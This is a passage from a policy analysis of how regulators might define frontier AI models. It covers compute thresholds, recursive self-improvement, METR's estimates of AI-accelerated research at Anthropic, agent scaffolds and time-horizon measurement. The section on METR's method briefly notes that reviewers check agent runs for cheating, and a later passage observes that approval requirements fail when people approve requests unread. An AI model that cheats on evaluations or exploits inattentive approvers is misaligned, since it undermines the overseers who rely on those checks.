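The proposals also differ on how to count compute when developers build a model from existing ones. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because the abilities of combined models do not simply add together. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule to hide computation. If the developer then trained the combination as a single model, the Forum would count the compute for all ten, for a total of at least 10^26 FLOP.

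In distillation, a cheaper "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Neither Erben and colleagues nor the Commission would count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total. The student can therefore benefit from a large training run that is not included in its own compute total.

The table applies three of the proposals to a hypothetical developer that fine-tunes its model, uses reinforcement learning, and buys no data but generates some privately with a larger model. Amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

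| Computation | Amount | Heim and Koessler | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Generating reusable private data | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Discarded runs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the larger model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** | **9** | **10.5** |

The model would exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, or 10 in these units, only under the Commission's rules. A threshold therefore needs a rule for what to count. Estimates are also imprecise, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure.

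### Why regulators chose compute

Scaling laws gave regulators a reason to expect that models trained with more compute would be more capable. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell by roughly a tenth with each tenfold increase in training compute. This held when developers divided the compute well between a bigger model and more data.

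*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) revised the advice on how to divide training compute between parameters and tokens. Its model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the earlier model Gopher, but was trained on more than four times as many tokens. The formula for training compute gives between 5 × 10^23 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP for each model. Chinchilla still did better on most tests, which is another reason not to judge scale by parameters alone.

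Compute predicts loss better than it predicts useful abilities. In Erben and colleagues' data on 231 language models, larger training runs generally achieved lower loss. But they describe the link between compute and average performance across many tasks as weak, and say that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

Another attraction of training compute was that it can be estimated before a model is trained. Belfield (2024) warns in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that if regulators wait for tests of a finished model, the model may already have caused serious harm or fallen into the wrong hands. Erben and colleagues think a developer can usually estimate training compute with high confidence shortly before pre-training begins, once it has committed the chips and money.

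Compute is also hard to manipulate. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making it much less capable, but that using less compute with the same methods generally produces a worse model.

A high threshold also leaves out nearly everyone, including most universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million, under an optimistic assumption about chip rental prices and excluding staff and experiments. But they also cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same run would cost about $7 million after seven years.

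Outsiders could also check the figures, in principle. Cloud companies already track how many chips their customers use and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that a customer's total use gives an upper limit on the size of any single training run, even if the company does not know what the customer was doing. Few customers have access to enough chips for a frontier run, so there would be few to examine.

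Regulators still rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had set up an independent technical way to verify them. Developers can split work between cloud companies or use their own data centres, which makes checking harder. Some chips already contain counters that record operations, but manufacturers designed these for debugging, not to resist tampering. The possibility of verifying compute is a reason to prefer it to less observable measures, but it does not make today's reports reliable.

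### A filter, not a measure of risk

Heim and Koessler defended compute as an initial filter but called it only a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is imperfect. For example, if each correlation were 0.8, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and compute and risk had no other connection, the correlation between them would be about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

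Heim and Koessler argued that cruder measures should trigger requirements that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. Under their proposal, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, could start at the threshold, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

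They also thought that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A hiring system can discriminate, and a model can reproduce private information, no matter how much compute it took to train them.

Bommasani and colleagues were more sceptical by June 2025. They advised against using compute thresholds alone and wrote that any thresholds governments do use may work best as an easily applied initial filter. Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of computation, and compute doesn't measure how many people will use a model or for what. They also warned that companies may ignore a law if they alone decide whether it applies to them, as had happened with an earlier AI policy in New York.

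If a compute threshold catches harmless models, later testing can clear them, but a dangerous model below the threshold may never be tested. The case for a compute threshold therefore depends mainly on how many dangerous models it misses and whether other rules cover them. A few unnecessary tests are a much smaller problem, especially for a developer that has just spent tens of millions of dollars on training.

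### Breakthrough scaling as a relative sign

The natural way to measure "breakthrough scaling" is as a multiple of the largest earlier training run. Belfield similarly defines frontier AI as multimodal foundation models that are trained with more compute than any earlier model and may pose significant risks to national security.

The ratio of a new training run's compute to the previous record means little without the record's date, because training runs keep getting larger. Erben and colleagues report that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Suppose the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and a new one uses 2 × 10^27, four times as much. If the record was set a year ago, the increase is roughly on trend. If it was set three months ago, the trend would account for a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5, so the new run is nearly three times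 as large as expected.

By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used 10,000 times as much compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-2, released four years earlier. That is an increase of about tenfold a year, well above the usual pace, though it was spread over more than one model generation.

A large multiple shows that a developer has gone far beyond previous experience. Scaling laws summarise past runs, so predictions from them become less certain for a run far outside that range. This uncertainty is a good reason to test more often during training, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists planned increases in model size among the factors that can affect when developers need to test.

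A fixed threshold instead depends on whether a training run has used more than a set amount of compute, which a developer can check without knowing anything about its competitors. But as ordinary runs grow, more models exceed the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think compute thresholds work best when they pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

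One possible relative rule would set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would cover a group of leading models, whereas a rule based on breakthrough scaling would cover only models that far exceeded the previous record. Both rules would need a reliable record of the largest runs, but no public one exists because developers seldom disclose their training compute. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and publish only the resulting threshold.

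The record would also need a single counting method. Compute estimates based on the model and those based on the hardware can differ by a factor of two, so a change of method alone could trigger a rule that applied to any run twice the size of the last record.

The date of the comparison also matters, because two companies may be training record-breaking models at the same time, each unaware of the other's plans. If the comparison were fixed when training starts, each developer would at least know which rules applied. Comparing each run with the record from a year earlier would also help. If each run were compared with the latest record instead, three successive doublings would make runs eight times larger without triggering a rule that applied to fourfold increases.

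Erben and colleagues also worry that leading companies could manipulate a relative threshold by choosing when to disclose their runs. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the record, and a company reveals a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP when the previous record was 5 × 10^26. The threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and a rival's model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would then fall below it.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given dangerous ability, even as a threshold tied to the largest training run rises with spending. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to halt large training runs, suggests adjusting the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less compute, which would normally mean lowering it. Lowering the threshold makes sense for a rule meant to catch every model with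 a given level of ability, whereas a rule meant to follow the leading developers would raise it.

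## When does a model count as learning by itself?

Partnership on AI's third sign is "self-learning capabilities exceeding current AI systems", but people apply "self-learning" to at least four things: training on unlabelled data, practice with an automatic grader, changes to a model's parameters after release, and a model's research towards its own successor. Unlabelled data and automatic graders are now ordinary, so they can hardly set a model apart. A model that kept changing after release, or that did most of the research for its successor, would much more plausibly count as paradigm-shifting.

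### Unlabelled data and automatic graders

Older image classifiers learned from photographs that people had labelled "cat" or "dog". A language model in pre-training needs no such labels, because the words it learns to predict are already in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. The model is only partly independent, since people still choose the text, design the model and decide when to stop training.

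Programs have learned by practising without a teacher since the 1950s, when Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a draughts program that improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero later learned Go from the rules alone. Games suit this method because the rules determine who won. When developers now train models on mathematics and programming, automatic checks determine whether the answers are right. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics.

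Some systems create their own training problems. In the research project *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model invented programming problems and solved them, while a separate program checked the results by running the code. People still built the checker and chose programming as the skill to practise.

One way to assess a model that learns by itself is to ask what replaces human judgement. In Go, the final score does so almost perfectly, but no comparable score shows whether a research idea is worth six months of work. Practice with a grader might therefore count as "exceeding current AI systems" if a developer made it work in a field that had lacked a reliable grader, but applying it to more programming problems would not.

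### Models that change after release

Developers of large language models have usually frozen the models' parameters at release. A chatbot that remembers a customer's name typically stores a note and adds it to the text the model reads next time, which leaves the parameters unchanged. Companies may also train later models on customers' conversations, but they can choose what goes into the training data and test the new model before releasing it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives such training its own category in a proposed scheme for disclosing how companies use their chips.

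A model that updated its own parameters while in use would be different. Simple recommendation systems have long done this, and researchers have tried it with language models. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model wrote its own training examples and learned from them, but repeated updates tended to make it worse at tasks it had learned earlier.

If a general-purpose model learned this way in public use, most methods of classifying models would stop working properly. Pre-release test results would apply to a version that no longer existed. Its training compute would keep rising, and copies serving different customers might develop different abilities. Such a model would need a new kind of oversight even if its benchmark scores were mediocre, which is a good reason to call it paradigm-shifting.

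### Models that help to build their successors

AI research differs from other skills because the gains can feed back into research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Salvaggio credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term for this loop, recursive self-improvement (RSI).

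A weak version of the loop already existed in 2025. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had found a way to speed up one piece of the code used to train Gemini, which cut training time by about 1%. A loop can therefore exist without causing an intelligence explosion. The outcome depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next. If a 10% gain in research speed leads to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total levels off at about 21%. If each gain leads to another of the same size, progress compounds for as long as that holds. If the gains grow, progress accelerates.

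AI companies made the ability to automate AI research a formal criterion in the safety policies they began publishing in September 2023. They worried that faster research could bring every other dangerous ability sooner, perhaps before safeguards were ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists automated AI research among the three most common threats in these policies, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Of the twelve companies with policies in December 2025, six covered it explicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon.

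The table gives the capability thresholds for AI research in the versions that three of them had in force at that time.

| Framework | One threshold | A second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | As useful as giving every researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
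| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company | Can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost |

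Some of these thresholds compare the model with a worker, and others measure the pace of progress. Before relying on a model, a company can test whether it does a junior researcher's job, although the company must first define that job. It can see an acceleration only after the model has been in use for some time. OpenAI uses both kinds of threshold and acknowledges the difference, calling a superhuman agent a leading indicator and faster progress a lagging one.

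The thresholds for pace also differ widely. Anthropic defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress in one year, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. OpenAI's higher threshold required progress five times as fast as in 2024. Google DeepMind gave no number.

### California's proposals

In November 2026 California's government published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a set of recommendations for the state's AI laws. One recommendation was a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), describes recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model can "design its own successor without human input".

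Taken literally, "without human input" is a very strict condition. Even approving the budget for a training run would count as input, and someone at the company will presumably do that. A developer could also keep one person signing off on the plans long after that person had stopped understanding them. Most of the acceleration that worries regulators could happen before a model meets the condition, while people still do a tenth of the work.

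Two bills followed on 7 December. AB 1 would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) would require developers to assess their frontier models for catastrophic risks before internal use as well as before release. Internal use matters here because a model can speed up its developer's research for months before any customer sees it.

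The other bill, SB 27, would limit the research itself. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two main mechanisms. The largest developers could use only a certain percentage of their computation for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents. They would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a frontier model's parameters before using the model to automate that research. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. Lifland and his co-authors want the bill to pass and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

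Neither the cap nor the waiting period requires anyone to prove that a model is improving itself. The cap applies even if people do all the research, so it is broader than the limit White describes in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, which is on computation for developing self-improvement abilities. If a model kept learning while in use, its parameters would never stop changing, so on a literal reading the waiting period would never end.

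SB 27 still needs a definition of frontier research. For a similar scheme, Dean and Larsen propose counting any computation that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit that frontier research is hard to define precisely and that companies might deliberately misclassify their work. Lifland and colleagues see another weakness in the bill, which exempts models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. They think algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below that threshold could already be better at research than the older, larger models that would be allowed after a waiting period of several months.

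*California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports a third proposal, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, for a temporary pause on developing recursive self-improvement. The pause would need a sharper distinction than SB 27 does, because officials enforcing it would have to separate the forbidden research from everything else a company does with AI tools.

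### How much research AI already does

One way to measure a model's contribution is to give it a whole research project, as in a study that Salvaggio describes. Researchers gave models the questions behind unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The models had to design the experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded the work. The models handled the engineering but failed badly at the rest. They ignored feedback and persisted with approaches that clearly had not worked.

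Each model had to manage its project alone, so a bad early decision could ruin the rest of the work. The study therefore can't show how much the same models would speed up researchers who chose the approach themselves and stopped the work when it was failing.

Another approach is to look at the laboratory's results, as METR did at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

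The team found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When the team included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

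Faster progress could have causes other than AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. At that share, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in the 1.9 figure. Without AI, Anthropic's progress would have been about 1.18 times the old pace, so AI made it about 1.6 times as fast. With the 1.4 figure, the same calculation gives about 1.3.

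Lorica notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller for messier work. METR also studied only one company for one period. Even so, because METR's study concerns the progress of real models, it is a more direct measure of what regulators care about than the NeurIPS study is.

An estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research was also the main reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines in November 2026. By December, its authors' median dates for a superhuman AI researcher all fell in 2027, the earliest in May, according to Lifland and colleagues. The speed-up estimate cannot establish those dates by itself, because a laboratory that works 1.6 times as fast with AI still depends on people for much of its work. The forecast also needs an assumption about how quickly that dependence will end.

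### Two possible cut-offs

The share of research done by humans falls gradually, so a regulator who wants a threshold must choose how low that share has to fall.

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to collect. By May 2026 Claude had written 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, as Salvaggio reports, so a threshold of half would have classified the company's research as mainly automated. (This 80% has nothing to do with METR's 80%, which is a share of the acceleration.) But writing code is only part of research. If AI speeds up only the coding, the gain in overall speed is:

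overall speed-up = 1 / (non-coding share + coding share / coding speed-up)

If researchers spend half their time coding and AI writes 80% of the code without taking any of their time, coding becomes five times as fast and research as a whole becomes 1.67 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes half as long as writing it would have, research becomes only 1.25 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, research would be at most twice as fast, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

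Readers discussing a post by METR's Thomas Kwa made a similar argument about bottlenecks. One said their team could now test more product ideas but still found good ones about as often as before. Because AI makes code easier to write, people also write programs they would otherwise have skipped, which raises AI's share of the code without replacing any human work. A threshold based on that share would therefore have been crossed early and would be a poor guide to how fast the next model will arrive. It would also be easy to manipulate, because the company decides what counts as AI-written and which code to include.

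A speed-up factor is closer to the actual concern. If the threshold were a doubling of the old pace, METR's main estimate of 1.9 would fall just short, but its confidence interval extends well to either side. The figure that includes other developers' models would be clearly below the threshold. The result also depends on access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and no outsider could have included them without the company's help.

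A regulator would also have to decide whether to count the whole acceleration (1.9 on the calculation above) or only the part caused by AI (1.6), and which baseline to use. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's older policy used 2018 to 2024. If officials instead compared each year with the one before, a company that doubled its pace and kept it there would cross the threshold only once.

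Anthropic's own thresholds leave room for disagreement. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' findings that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold had already been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had passed an early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But if specialists with months of access can only call a crossing plausible, a court would find it very hard to decide whether a company had broken a rule.

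Surveying staff does not solve the problem either. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected to its use of an internal survey on how much the models helped, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research found that people answer such questions poorly. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration before full automation. That would be a serious omission in any threshold that is met only when AI completely replaces researchers.

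### If full automation is a long way off

Some researchers expect the last human contributions to take much longer to replace. In 2025, for example, Ege Erdil argued that full automation was still decades away.

A common argument for later dates is that research depends on things, especially experiments, that do not speed up along with the researchers. A company with ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips cannot run ten times as many large experiments. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

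Salvaggio instead objects that automatic graders make models better at tasks that software can check, but not necessarily at deciding which questions to ask. Many agents built on the same model may also settle on the same ideas, so adding agents brings less variety than adding people would. The NeurIPS study supports this view, though it covers only the models of mid-2026.

Experts had already disagreed along such lines at a workshop in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, set out the assumptions behind their positions and the evidence that might help settle their disagreement. For example, if experiments or human judgement are the real constraint, the speed-up from AI should level off even as AI's share of the code approaches 100%.

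The best cut-off depends on how long a laboratory takes to go from doubled progress to full automation. The AI Futures Project forecasts that this might take about a year, so a threshold at doubling would give regulators barely enough warning. On Erdil's forecast, a laboratory could cross the same threshold more than a decade before people became unnecessary. During those years, rules designed for a self-improving machine would apply to companies whose staff had very good tools.

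## When does the ability to act in the world set a model apart?

Partnership on AI's fourth sign is that a model "enables direct real-world actions". A language model produces only text or other data, so it cannot take such an action by itself. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to software that carries out the instructions it writes.

### How software turns a model into an agent

Developers call this software a scaffold. Suppose a customer asks an agent to claim a refund because a shop has cut the price of a television they bought last month. The scaffold gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and the customer's email account. The model writes a plan and then a request to open the shop's website. The scaffold opens the page and adds its contents to the model's input. The model finds the shop's price-match policy and requests another action, perhaps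 a search for the receipt. This loop of planning, tool use and observation continues until the model reports that the task is done or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost.

The scaffold also supplies memory. A long task can produce more text than the model can process at once, so the scaffold saves notes and brings back the relevant ones. It also enforces permissions. The model can write a request to pay someone, but no money moves unless the scaffold passes the request on. A developer can make the agent wait for approval, cap its spending or cut off its email without changing the model's parameters.

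The ability to act is hard to capture in any definition written for models, because it depends on the system a model is used in. One copy of a model can answer questions in a chat window while another copy, with the same parameters, handles a company's invoices. A single system can also combine several models, with one sorting the mail, another drafting replies and a third checking them, and none of them has to be near the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against judging a whole system by one component examined in isolation, which it calls an abstraction error.

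OpenAI sells agents of this kind to consumers under the name Dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the television refund as an example, along with noticing a rise in an internet bill and looking for apartments across several websites. Dots keep working between conversations, and OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). They can already send email through accounts the user connects, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Meta says its rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million users in the US and Canada within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

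Much of what a Dot can do depends on product settings. For example, it starts the refund request only after the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites with stored passwords. They can also complete purchases with the user's approval through a feature called Wallet, but only for subscribers in the US. If OpenAI removed the approval step, Dots would act much more independently even though the model was the same.

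Cost matters too. When Dots launched in September 2026, only subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that this was partly because Dots needed so much computation. The company added them to the cheaper Plus plan in December, after making its models more efficient.

### How METR measures what an agent can do

An agent with access to tools may still use them poorly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed measuring this skill by how long a person would need for the hardest tasks an agent could complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

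METR first has people do the tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, its length is two hours. METR estimates the length of some tasks because it has no reliable timings for them.

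Next it chooses a scaffold for the model, using a small set of practice tasks to fix spurious failures. The agent then attempts each task in a larger set six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can produce. Reviewers check the runs for cheating and correct the scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^s)

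Here t is the time a person needs, H is the agent's time horizon, and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance of success is 50%. For an agent with a horizon of four hours and an s of 1, the curve gives:

| Time a person needs | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent succeeds | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

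METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, and this agent's would be one hour. If the curve held up to 99%, its horizon at that level would be under two and a half minutes. People who let an agent spend their money will want a success rate closer to 99% than to 50%, but METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

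### Where the measure runs out of tasks

Horizons grew quickly after GPT-5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. In November 2026 METR published results on a new suite with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports second-hand that GPT-6 Astra reached about a working week and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

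The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. It came from a suite of 228 tasks that METR (2026) introduced in January, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. If all 31 took exactly eight hours, an agent with a 32-hour horizon on the curve above should solve about 25 of them, and one with a 64-hour horizon about 28, a difference of only three tasks. By May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was warning that results above 16 hours on this suite were unreliable.

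Longer tasks help, but they are expensive to time. Faisal reports that most human times in the November suite are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters in the older data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at eight hours could really be at three and a half or at eighteen.

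The choice of statistical method is also a serious problem for any rule based on time horizons. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A rule with an eight-hour threshold would have covered a model estimated at nine hours before the correction, but might not have covered it afterwards.

Defining a jump as a multiple of the previous time horizon is also unreliable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that required a tenfold increase would have been far too easy to meet in the early years.

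### Benchmark tasks and real work

Unlike much real work, METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that software can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's coding agents finished research tasks without human help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

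A METR-style curve drawn through the middle of the two October bands crosses 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, both far short of a working week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that extrapolations from METR's chart give an 80% horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's data does, and 41 times as long as similar data from Google does.

Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, while an employee who knows the code might finish in a fraction of the time. OpenAI's researchers may also have stepped in when an agent would eventually have succeeded, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Naam's 33 and 41 were converted from Epoch's index to METR's horizons, rather than measured by testing the same models directly. Still, these factors probably don't explain the whole gap.

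Other tests on real work gave similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR asked models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and Faisal writes that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough. Claude Opus 5.5 came close, though, while every model a year earlier had fallen clearly short.

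A long horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can do long, well-specified technical tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can do a job without supervision.

### What a large budget adds

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century.

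The model should not be credited with a horizon of 880,000 hours. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people or agents could do them at the same time. Part of the search for a proof can be divided this way, since agents can try different approaches, though they may also have to build on one another's results.

Repeated attempts help most where a success is easy to recognise. If an agent has a 1% chance of proving a difficult step and its attempts are independent, 500 attempts give it an over 99% chance of at least one success, and a proof-checker can pick out the one that worked. But if the chance were one in a billion, even 10,000 attempts would almost certainly fail. More attempts can make up for a low chance of success, but they do little when that chance is close to zero. They are also less useful for a task like negotiating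 a contract, where no checker exists and each attempt means another email to the same person.

The skill at each step of the proof comes mainly from the model, the division of labour from the system around it, and the 10,000 agents and 88 hours from the budget. OpenAI could find out how much each contributed by rerunning the problem with a hundred agents, or by putting an older model into the same set-up. It would also have to establish where the main idea came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

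Some OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). A customer on the $20-a-month Plus plan would take about 96 years to spend that much. If the researchers' agents do something that the customer's Dot cannot, the difference may come entirely from the budget rather than the model.

METR's horizons also depend on the scaffold and the amount of computation allowed, so each one is a result for a model in a particular set-up. They can still be useful measures of the model if the evaluator uses a good scaffold, allows enough computation and reports both.

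### Four ways to write action into a definition

A definition could refer to an agent's autonomy, its access to tools, the length of the tasks it can complete unsupervised, or the permissions it has when deployed. The EU's AI Act mentions autonomy and tools among its criteria for designating a model.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, which goes from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer as the agent's autonomy increases. A Dot that waits for permission to buy something makes its user roughly an approver. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. Autonomy is therefore a poor test of a model, because a developer can easily give a weak model full autonomy.

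Tool access is easier to check, but it now covers far too many models, since any chatbot that can search the web has a tool. The test would need a list of the tools that matter, and one general tool, such as running code on an internet-connected computer, can replace most of the others.

The length of unsupervised work can refer to elapsed time or to a time horizon measured in a standard scaffold. If the test is elapsed time, an agent stuck in a loop for a week would pass and a quick, capable one might not. A time horizon is evidence about the model, subject to the errors described above.

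Permissions are the most concrete of the four. A provider knows whether its agent can spend money, send messages in someone's name or start copies of itself, and it can set limits on each. However, requiring approval protects people only if they read what they approve, and someone who gets two hundred requests a day probably won't.

The tests come apart when applied to three invented cases:

| Test | Modest model that makes payments without approval | Leading model in a chat window, without tools | The same leading model, doing research for days in a sealed environment |
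|---|---|---|---|
| High autonomy | Yes | No | Yes |
| Access to tools | Yes | No | Yes |
| Horizon of eight hours or more in a standard scaffold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permission to affect outside systems | Yes | No | No |

Only the horizon test identifies the leading model in both of its uses, because it is really a test of capability. It would fit better under Partnership on AI's first sign than under its fourth. The other tests identify the modest model with the payment account, which may well need rules even though it is not at the frontier.

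### Regulating the system or the model

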